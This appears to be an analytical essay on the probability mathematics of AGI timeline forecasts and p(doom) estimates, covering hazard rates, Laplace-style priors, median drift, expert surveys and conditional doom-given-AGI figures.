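The forecast can fall even when the hazard in every case is constant or rising. Suppose the hazard in the easy case starts at 20% and climbs a point a year, while the hazard in the hard case stays at 2%. After five years without AGI, the easy hazard is 25%, but the forecaster's probability that AGI is easy has dropped from 50% to 24%, and her chance for the coming year has dropped from 11% to 7.6%. So accelerating AI progress isn't enough to justify raising "within ten years" each year. The hazard has to rise fast enough to outweigh the growing evidence that AGI is hard.

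A falling answer doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks the hazard itself is falling. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) points out that the same population survival curve can come from individuals with different constant risks or from individuals whose own risk declines. Likewise, a forecaster who is certain that the hazard will go from 11% to 6.8% to 4.1% gives the same answers as the uncertain one above in every year without AGI. They would respond differently to other evidence. A breakthrough might persuade the uncertain forecaster that AGI is easy after all, and take her most of the way back to 89%.

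### Forecasts from the absence of AGI alone

Assuming only two possible hazards makes the arithmetic easy, but it is arbitrary. Several people have instead tried to spread their uncertainty over all possible hazards and work out what follows from the years without AGI alone.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) model the arrival of AI as a yearly toss of a coin with an unknown weighting. They count 56 tosses since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the founding of the field. If the coin came up "AI" 90% of the time, the chance of 56 misses would be 1 in 10⁵⁶. At 10% it would be 0.3%, at 1% it would be 57%, and at one in a million it would be nearly 100%. The misses therefore nearly rule out a high yearly chance of AI but barely distinguish between low ones. A forecaster deciding whether AI should take 200 years or 2 million must still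 rely almost entirely on their starting opinion. Muehlhauser and Salamon use the coin only to get a starting point, to which a forecaster would add other evidence.

Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest recipe for that starting opinion. It treats every hazard between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next H trials makes nearly everything cancel, which leaves

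R = H / (n + 1 + H)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) reports that at the start of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. Those early probabilities were unreasonably high, and Davidson argues that the initial excess optimism also inflates the later figures.

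The rule has another fault, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate with two seismologists. Both have seen ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten yearly trials and finds 52%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by cutting time ever more finely. After T empty years, the chance of nothing in the next t years becomes 1/(1 + t/T), so that

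R = H / (T + H)

This version always gives a one-half chance that the event will happen within a further period as long as the wait so far. Seventy years after Dartmouth, the probability of AGI within ten years is therefore 12.5%, and if AGI has still not arrived ten years later, it falls to 11%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, gives probabilities that are too high when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

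Davidson's model lets the forecaster put that reason in. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost, and keeps Laplace's structure but makes four inputs adjustable:

- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the very first trial, which Laplace sets at one half
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate
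- the date from which failures count
- what counts as a trial

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson mostly uses v = 1. If N is 100, a hundred failures lower the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With v = 10, they would lower it only to 1 in 110, which he thinks is too small a change. With v = 0.1, they would lower it to 1 in 1,100, which he thinks is too large.

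The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimates it from rough comparisons with three groups: ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build (he lists eleven, with a median completion time of 75 years), inventions that transformed work, and notable mathematical conjectures, which are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He considers each of these arguments weak and settles on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The ten-year probabilities that follow are calculated by counting each calendar year since 1956 as one trial.

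| Year, if AGI has not arrived | Laplace (1 in 2) | First trial 1 in 100 | First trial 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 91% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 1966 | 48% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 1986 | 24% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 16% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| 2026 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

Seventy years of failure cut the Laplace forecaster's answer by 79 percentage points and the last forecaster's by less than one. Davidson explains the difference with the example of a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she arrived thinking that rain had a 1 in 2 chance each day, she should now say 1 in 12. If she arrived thinking 1 in 50, she should now say 1 in 60, because she expected ten dry days. A sceptic therefore can't derive a very low probability of AGI from the field's long record of failure. In Davidson's model, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from having thought, before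 anyone tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

For the same reason, the start date matters less than one might think. Counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if it is 1 in 300. Starting at 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives about 0.2% if every year counts equally. Davidson argues that an ancient year should count as only a small fraction of a trial because it contained far less technological progress than a modern one. With that correction, the period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 trials, and a forecaster who starts with 1 in 300 still gets about 3%.

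The definition of a trial makes more difference. Instead of calendar years, Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the largest amount of computation used to develop one AI system, as a trial. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. With either alternative, the yearly hazard is roughly the chance per trial multiplied by the number of trials that year. Failures keep lowering the chance per trial, but if investment speeds up, the number of trials per year can grow faster than that chance shrinks. The hazard then rises, and the probability of AGI "within ten years" can rise during years without AGI. The size of the rise depends on spending. With one set of assumptions, Davidson gets a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run reaches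 $100 million and 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

Davidson also gets a rising hazard by assuming that AGI needs several separate achievements. The chance of completing them all in a given year, if that hasn't already happened, is tiny at first. It grows as more of them could have been finished, then slowly declines as continued failure suggests that at least one is very hard. This fits the common-sense view that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. If this model and the simple one have the same chance of success in the first hundred years, they agree to within a factor of two after a few decades, so requiring several achievements changes the early forecasts much more than the present ones.

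Davidson's overall estimate in 2021, after giving some weight to AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Epoch AI puts the median of the resulting distribution after 2100, at least seventy years later than the Metaculus crowd's. The definitions of AGI differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. Nearly all of it must come from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, which is what AI systems can already do and how quickly they are improving. His model still suggests that, after seventy years of AI research, a few more years without AGI should by themselves barely lower the probability of AGI within ten years, unless the forecaster has recently come to believe in a high hazard. Someone who now puts that probability at 50% or more has come to believe in one, so the next few years without AGI would be much more informative for her than the last seventy,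 and the two-hazard table is a better guide to her forecast than Laplace's rule.

### Can someone say "50% within ten years" for decades?

A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard of 6.7% a year can coherently keep her probability of "AGI within ten years" at about 50%. She can even announce beforehand that she won't change her answer while AGI has not arrived.

Her forecast faces a different test. By her own numbers, each decade had a one in two chance of passing without AGI, so the probability of three such decades in a row was ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. This calculation works only for windows that don't overlap. If she repeats her forecast every January for thirty years, 21 of her ten-year windows will have closed without AGI by the end. Treating them as 21 independent failures would give odds of about 1 in 2 million, but that is badly wrong because a single late arrival makes all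 of them fail together.

The test also works if her answers vary, or if she had fresh reasons each time. A sceptic could stake $1 against AGI at her odds, then put all his money on the same bet at the start of each new decade. At 50% his money doubles each time, so after three decades without AGI he has $8. She considers each bet fair, so she must expect him to have $1 on average, and must have thought his chance of ever reaching $8 was at most one in eight. If she had said 50%, 30% and 60% instead, the limit would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14%.

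A one-in-eight result is not damning, because out of eight such forecasters with sound and unrelated forecasts, one would look this bad on average. How far to mark her down depends on the alternative. Suppose an onlooker began with even odds that her 50% was right or that the true chance was only 10% per decade. Three decades without AGI have a 12.5% probability on the first view and 73% on the second, so he should now give her about a 15% chance of being right. A forecast of "50% within two years" reaches the same point after six years, while one with a twenty-year window takes sixty. Forecasts that place AI 15 to 25 years ahead can therefore be repeated for decades before the record counts this much against them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that these were the most common forecasts among experts and laypeople alike.

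The forecaster should apply the onlooker's reasoning to herself. Repeating 50% without any news is coherent if she is certain that the annual hazard is 6.7%, but it is hard to see how anyone could be certain of that for a technology nobody has built. If she is unsure, decades without AGI should lower her answer, unless she also expects the hazard to rise at just the rate that cancels this effect. That is possible but would be a coincidence, so she should be able to explain why she expects it.

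She would more probably appeal to new evidence. The forecaster with even odds on a 20% or a 2% hazard starts at 54% and falls to 27% after ten years without AGI. To return to 54%, she needs evidence that is 7.6 times as probable if AGI is easy as if it is hard. To do so after each of three such decades, she needs combined evidence that is about 440 times as probable. Progress in AI may well have been informative enough in some decades, but she should be able to name the developments that persuaded her, and she could not have counted on them in advance.

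## Should the median date and the "years until AGI" move as time passes?

A forecaster who says "50% within ten years" has also named a median arrival date, ten years from now. Time alone has a mechanical effect on that date, even though a date has no deadline to run out. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates the forecaster had considered, so the mean and median of the remaining dates are later, or at least no earlier. Lewis, answering an objection to his account of deadline questions, does not challenge the claim that time alone has no mechanical effect on the question "what date will X happen?"

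### One year at a constant hazard

The mean arrival date is an average of calendar dates, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities. If the forecaster is coherent, each probability has an expected change of zero. The dates are fixed, so the mean date, if finite, is a martingale, which means that its expected change is also zero. The median is not a weighted average, and its expected change need not be zero, even for a coherent forecaster.

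On 1 January 2027, the forecaster with a 10% yearly hazard has a mean wait of 9.5 years and a median wait of 6.6 years. If AGI arrives during the year, the mean and median dates both move earlier, to the actual arrival date.

| | 1 January 2027 | Change if no AGI in 2027 (90%) | Average change if AGI arrives in 2027 (10%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean date | mid-2036 | 1 year later | 9.0 years earlier | 0 |
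| Median date | mid-2033 | 1 year later | 6.1 years earlier | 0.29 years later |

The expected change over the year is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9.0 = 0 for the mean and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.1 = 0.29 years for the median. At any moment before AGI arrives, the median's expected drift is 0.31 years per year. At a constant hazard h, the median wait is 0.69/h, where 0.69 is ln 2. In a short interval dt, the median moves later by dt if AGI does not arrive. With probability h·dt, AGI arrives and the median moves earlier by 0.69/h. The expected drift is therefore (1 − 0.69)dt, whatever the hazard. The figure for the whole year is lower because the drift stops if AGI arrives partway through.

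Her mean and median will both end up at the true arrival date, which she expects to be mid-2036 on average. Her mean is already mid-2036, but her median is 2.9 years earlier, so it will drift later on average. The same is true of any forecast with a long tail of late dates, because the tail makes the mean later than the median.

Lewis expects a forecast of a skewed quantity to drift towards its most likely value, with a small chance of a jump into the tail. That fits his example, the market value of a start-up that will probably fail. When an event has a constant hazard, its forecast date drifts the other way. The most likely time of arrival is always the present, and each year that passes without the event moves the mean date further from the date that was originally most likely.

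### The speed of the median

Let q be the median date, measured on the same scale as the present time t. By definition, half of the probability that has survived to t also survives to q:

S(q) = ½ S(t)

As time passes without AGI or other news, the right-hand side falls at the rate ½h(t)S(t), which equals h(t)S(q). The left-hand side falls at the rate h(q)S(q) multiplied by the speed at which q moves. Setting the two equal gives

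dq/dt = h(t) / h(q)

If the hazard of AGI is 3% now and 10% at the median date, the median moves 0.3 years later for each year that passes without AGI. Thirty days at 3% add up to the same hazard as nine days at 10%, so after thirty days without AGI, the median must move nine days later to keep the probability of AGI by that date at one half.

The median can therefore move later by more than one year per year only if the hazard is lower at the median than it is now. (A rolling-horizon answer rises or falls depending on the same comparison, with the end of the window in place of the median.) The median dates of the three forecasters who all said "49% within ten years", shown below in decimal years, illustrate how much the shape of the hazard matters.

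| Hazard | 1 January 2027 | After one empty year | After five empty years | Median "years until AGI" after five empty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 2% | 2037.1 | 2037.3 | 2038.7 | 6.7 |
| Constant at 6.5% | 2037.3 | 2038.3 | 2042.3 | 10.3 |
| Falling from 11% to 2% | 2037.8 | 2043.6 | 2061.2 | 29.2 |

The third forecaster's median moves nearly six years later in one year, and more than 23 years later in five, without any bad news. Her hazard is an extreme case, but uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. The forecaster who gives even odds to a 20% and a 2% hazard starts with a median of 2035, which becomes 2051 after five years without AGI. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule always puts the median as far ahead as the wait has already lasted, so the median moves two years later per year, from 2096 if one asks in 2026 to 2116 if one asks in 2036. A median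 that moves more than one year later per year is therefore not in itself a sign of confusion.

The formula never gives a negative number, so a median that moves earlier always needs an explanation other than the passage of time. A median that stays still for years usually needs one too, as does a flat "AGI by 2030" forecast.

### The years remaining

The median time remaining, q − t, changes at the rate h(t)/h(q) − 1. It shrinks if the hazard is higher at the median date than now, and grows if the hazard is lower then.

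Statisticians have names for both versions of this quantity. *reslife* (2023), which describes software for calculating them, calls them the mean and the median residual lifetime, and notes that the mean is much harder to compute because it requires an integral. That integral runs over the whole of the remaining tail, which will matter shortly. Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, give the rule for the mean time remaining m:

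dm/dt = h(t)m − 1

The −1 is there because each year that passes shortens every possible wait by a year. The other term comes from ruling out the waits that would have ended just now. They had probability h·dt and almost no length, so removing them raises the average by hm·dt. At a constant hazard, m is 1/h, so the two terms cancel and the expected number of years until AGI stays the same.

If the hazard instead climbs steadily from 3% a year now to 10% a year at the median, the median is 10.7 years away and the mean is 11.8 years away. The current hazard times the mean time remaining, hm, is 0.35. So while AGI hasn't arrived, the mean time remaining currently shrinks by 0.65 years per year, and the mean date moves later by 0.35 years per year.

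By the same rule, the mean date is a martingale for any hazard, not just a constant one. The mean date is t + m. It moves later by hm·dt if AGI does not arrive and earlier by m if AGI does arrive, which has probability h·dt, so the expected change is zero. The mean time remaining should fall by exactly one year per year on average, counting the case in which AGI arrives.

### Forecasts that include "never"

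All of this assumes that the mean is finite. Two of the Samotsvety forecasters give some probability to "never", and even 1% is enough to make the mean infinite. The mean wait can also be infinite when the event is certain to happen eventually, if the distribution has a long enough tail, as it does under Sevilla and Erdil's rule.

The usual remedy is to report the median, which exists as long as the probability that AGI never arrives is below one half. But that probability grows with each year without AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI will never arrive, and otherwise a 10% chance that it arrives in any given year if it hasn't already.

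| 1 January, no AGI yet | Probability of "never" | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 2036 |
| 2032 | 30% | 2043 |
| 2037 | 42% | 2055 |
| 2040 | 49.6% | 2085 |
| 2041 | 52% | none |

Her median shifts later by thirty years between 2037 and 2040, and after that she no longer has one. Her beliefs have changed smoothly throughout, and her probability of AGI by a fixed date would show this far better than the median.

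Another remedy is to ask for the date on the assumption that AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such dates, with the probability of arrival before 2100 asked separately. The forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A conditional date has a finite mean if the assumption sets a final date, but it is no longer a martingale. On the assumption that AGI arrives, the forecaster in the table has a mean wait of 9.5 years, the same as the forecaster who is sure of a 10% hazard, but she gives AGI only an 8% chance of arriving in the coming year. Her conditional mean will therefore move a year later with probability 92% and about nine years earlier with probability 8%, which averages to 0.2 years later. A reader who sees such a date slip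 should check the probability of arrival before drawing any conclusion.

Surveys differ in how they handle respondents who answer "never". For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses from about 550 invitations. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could give any year up to 5000 or tick "never". "Never" was the answer of 4.1% for the year of 50% probability and 16.5% for the year of 90% probability. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

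Even so, the 50% years had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. These are averages over people rather than over one person's possible dates, but the problem is the same. With roughly 160 dated answers, one respondent who writes 5000 instead of 2040 raises the mean by about 18 years. A median over people can include "never" because those answers only have to be ranked last. At a 2006 Dartmouth conference, 41% of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. That poll has no mean, but its median answer is "more than fifty years".

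Grace and colleagues instead fitted a gamma curve to each researcher's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. Because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, this method assigns no probability to "never", even if the respondents did.

### "Always twenty years away"

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. This can mean that one person keeps giving the same twenty-year forecast, or that different people in different decades have each given it. Only the first case raises a question of coherence.

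Repeating a median of "twenty years" without news is consistent only if the hazard is constant at about 3.4% a year. This raises the same difficulties as repeating "50% within ten years", but they develop half as fast. Someone who names a fairly precise date has much less room to push it back without news, because a precise date implies a low hazard now and a high one later, so a year without AGI should hardly move the median date.

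The mathematician I. J. Good is a useful case because he gave several dates, sometimes with a range. Muehlhauser (2016) traced them to their sources in a historical review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within a century, which puts the middle of his range in 1979. In 1962, he guessed that machines would lead an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

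So his forecasts put AI 20, 16 and 24 years away, which roughly fits the jibe. Suppose that his 1959 range held about two-thirds of his probability and was symmetrical in proportion, as his wording suggests. Eleven years without AI should then have moved his median by less than one year, to about 1980. If the range held only half of his probability, the median should have moved to about 1982, but it moved to 1994. The passage of time explains at most a few years of that fifteen-year shift. The rest was news, error or a change of target, since an ultraintelligent machine is a more demanding target than a useful artificial brain. News is a plausible explanation because researchers learned a good deal in the 1960s about how hard the problem was.

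Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, instead kept his date fixed, so the years remaining shrank as time passed. He called his forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 one of his "consistent" predictions.

Most of the evidence about different people comes from one collection. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the 50% year where the source gave one, and his own judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years". Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The predictions do peak in that range, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence that experts prefer this distance, but nearly two-thirds fall outside it.

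They considered two explanations for the pattern. One was that predictors choose a distance near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The other was that predictors expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support the second explanation, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of it. The career explanation fits the peak, but many others would too, and the data do not test it.

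The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Kurzweil, Good and three others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. He found that 36% of all predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers. The groups are small, so these percentages are rough. The peak in that range remained after the correction, but it looks more like a habit of AGI enthusiasts than of the whole field.

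A better test of "always" is whether the distance depends on when the prediction was made. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cleaned the same collection by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by one person within ten years, which left 65 entries. The correlation between a prediction's date and its distance was only 0.13. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distances, with a median of about thirty years rather than twenty. This is the strongest support for the jibe, but AI Impacts points out that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so their similarity isn't surprising. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the median, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, probably because people with exciting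 views are more likely to publish them.

Muehlhauser also found the collection narrow. Of the 65 predictions, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, so hardly anyone in those two decades was predicting that AI was "twenty years away". Muehlhauser concluded from several histories of the field that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

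Muehlhauser also found that some of the most quoted early forecasts were less bold than their reputation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. His review was short and, by his own account, unsystematic, but a poll from the time is much better evidence of what researchers expected than quotations remembered later.

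Repeated surveys since then don't show a constant distance either. Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks, and the median in their own survey was about 27 years ahead. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI 24 years away. These similar results don't show that the distance stayed constant, because the two surveys used different definitions. On the HLMI question, the distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found a shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

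People who repeat the jibe usually mean that today's dates are too early as well. The early AI scientists did expect human-level AI much too soon, but they were few, and their overoptimism was a single episode rather than a pattern that has held for decades. Recent forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Those forecasts covered near-term progress, so they don't settle when AGI will arrive, but they are a poor reason to add twenty years to anyone's date.

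## Which versions of p(doom) can drift without incoherence?

Unlike "AGI by 2030", "my p(doom) is 10%" doesn't specify the event being forecast. People use p(doom) for at least five different quantities, and coherence constrains them differently.

| Version | What happens to the event when someone asks again | Must the expected change be zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Doom by 2100 | stays the same | yes |
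| Doom ever | stays the same | yes |
| Doom within the next hundred years | its deadline moves | no |
| Risk per year | a new year replaces the old one | no |
| Doom given that AGI is built | stays the same, but so does a condition that may turn out false | only if the expectation also assumes AGI |

A "yes" in the last column still allows a forecast that will probably fall, as "AGI by 2030" does.

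### Doom by a date, and doom ever

In his 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at "~5%", where existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A year later he had raised the figure to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument. The event and deadline were the same, so this was a real revision. It was compatible with coherent forecasting, since a coherent forecaster at 5% can give herself up to a 50% chance of reaching 10% at some point. Expecting advanced AI sooner should also raise the probability of "doom by 2070", because more of the dangerous period then falls before the deadline, so the revision doesn't by itself show that Carlsmith came to think AI more dangerous.

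Time alone has little effect on this version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Someone who held all three views and reached the end of 2030 without a catastrophe would lower her figure for 2100 from 10% to 9.1%. So if a person's "doom by 2100" moves by five points in a year or two, nearly all of the change must have some other cause. (Every recorded p(doom) dates from before any doom, so the balancing jump to 100% never shows up in the data.)

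"Doom ever" has no deadline. Grace and colleagues used this version in 2022 and 2023, asking AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% both times, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, which is well within sampling error. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier. These results are consistent because news that AI will arrive sooner, but be no more dangerous, raises the probability of "doom by 2050" but not of "doom ever".

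The probability given for one version also limits what can consistently be given for another. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked a separate random group the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) points out that a 5% chance within a hundred years implies at least a 5% chance for all time. The mean without the time limit was higher, as it should be, although the gap is small enough to be chance. A third group was asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. That is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause it, so it should get a lower probability, but the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points between two p(doom) figures can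 come from the wording alone.

### The next hundred years, and the risk per year

The best-known rolling version is by the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* put the existential risk from unaligned AGI at 1 in 10 over the next century. The book appeared in March 2020, so his window closes in March 2120. If he repeated "1 in 10 over the next century" today, the window would close in late 2126. It would no longer include the almost seven years that have passed safely, and would include the same number of years after March 2120.

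As with "AGI within ten years", the estimate rises or falls depending on whether the yearly risk at the far end of the window is higher or lower than the risk now. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to peak within a few decades, when AI first outstrips human control, and to be lower after that. Their hundred-year figure should therefore fall slowly as safe years pass. With a risk of 0.2% a year now and 0.1% a year a century from now, it would lose about one percentage point per decade. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveats that readers should not take his numbers to be precise and that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". A drift of one point per decade is far too small to matter for such an estimate, though it could matter a great deal for a ten-year window.

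Risk per year is the hazard of doom, and forecasters can derive it from the other versions. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians for rapid progress imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and about 0.1% for the rest of the century. These figures are rough because medians across people do not subtract exactly. An expert who held these views would give 0.2% for the coming year if asked in 2040 and 0.1% if asked in 2060, having learned only that no catastrophe had happened. The answers concern different years, so they need not match on average. By contrast, doom in a named year, such as 2060, is a fixed event, so the expected change in its probability is zero.

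Spreading Ord's 1 in 10 evenly over a century also gives about 0.1% a year. But this conversion assumes the risk is constant, so it can't show which way the rolling figure should move, which depends on how the risk changes over time.

### Doom given AGI

Much of the argument about AI risk is about how dangerous AGI would be if someone built it. Two funders have offered prizes for essays that changed their minds about this conditional question. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked how likely an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system" would be if someone developed AGI by 2070. The deadline applies to AGI, not to the catastrophe. The Future Fund (2022) used nearly the same condition in an earlier contest and gave its own answer, 15%.

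If doom here means doom caused by AGI, it cannot happen without AGI, and the conditional probability is a ratio:

P(doom | AGI) = P(doom) / P(AGI)

For a coherent forecaster, the top and the bottom are both martingales. The ratio of two martingales need not be one.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory will find out tomorrow whether a fast but poorly understood training method works, and the forecaster thinks both results are equally likely. If the method works, AGI becomes likely, and nobody will understand it well. If the method fails, only a slower and safer route to AGI remains.

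| | P(AGI) | Doom given AGI | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow, if the method works | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Tomorrow, if it fails | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| Today | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Her probability of AGI today has to be 60% and her probability of doom 15%, because each must equal the average of its possible values tomorrow. Her probability of doom given AGI is therefore 15/60, or 25%, today. But the average of its two possible values tomorrow is 20%, so she can coherently expect it to fall by five percentage points.

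It would be a mistake for her to say 20% today. The two results are equally likely, but they are not equally likely *given that AGI is built*. Most of the futures that contain AGI are ones in which the method works:

P(works | AGI) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 75%

With these weights, the expected value of tomorrow's figure is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%, the same as today's. So the rule of zero expected change holds again when we take the expectation conditional on AGI.

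Suppose a contract pays $100 if AGI leads to doom, and the buyer gets the price back if nobody ever builds AGI. Nobody could collect after doom, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of events. The contract costs $25 today, and a trader who knows that tomorrow's average price is $20 sells one now, planning to buy it back. If the method works, he buys it back for $30 and has a 90% chance of losing $5, because both trades are refunded if AGI is never built. If the method fails, he pays $10 and has a 30% chance of gaining $15. The two cases are equally likely, and his expected loss in the first equals his expected gain in the second, $4.50, so he can't expect to profit from the predictable fall in price.

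The same reasoning gives the size and direction of the drift in general. Write M for today's probability of AGI and R for today's conditional figure, with M′ and R′ for tomorrow's. The probability of doom is M × R today and M′ × R′ tomorrow, and its expected change is zero, so

E(M′R′) = MR

The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Since E(M′) = M, this becomes

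E(R′) = R − Cov(M′, R′) / M

In the example, the covariance is 0.03, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the five-point fall. If the covariance is zero, so is the expected change. Forecasters should expect the conditional figure to fall when news that makes AGI more likely also makes it look more dangerous, and to rise when such news makes it look less dangerous.

For the second case, suppose tests are equally likely to show that advanced AI is hard to control, which would frighten governments into blocking most development, or that it is easy to control, which would clear the way. The alarming result would put P(AGI) at 30% and P(doom | AGI) at 30%, while the reassuring one would put them at 90% and 10%. P(doom) is 9% today and stays there after either result. P(doom | AGI) is 15% today, but its expected value after the tests is 20%, so someone who tracks only that figure should expect the danger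 to appear to grow.

The passage of time can produce the same kind of drift without any experiment. Many people think an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one, because we would have had less time to learn how to control it. Suppose a forecaster, using the contest's condition of AGI by 2070, thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, failing that, a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2070. She gives an early AGI a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and a late one 10%. Two-thirds of her probability of AGI by 2070 falls in the early period, so her probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is about 23%. If 2040 passes without AGI, that probability drops to 10%, although her opinion of how dangerous AGI would be on any given date has not changed. If she thought AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived, the years without AGI would not change her probability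 of catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

This complicates the Future Fund's contest. The fund listed the chance of AGI by January 2043, which it put at 20%, separately from the risk given AGI, which it put at 15%. It set prize thresholds of 7% and 35% for the risk question. An essay arguing only that AGI will come late could move the forecaster above most of the way from 23% to 10%.

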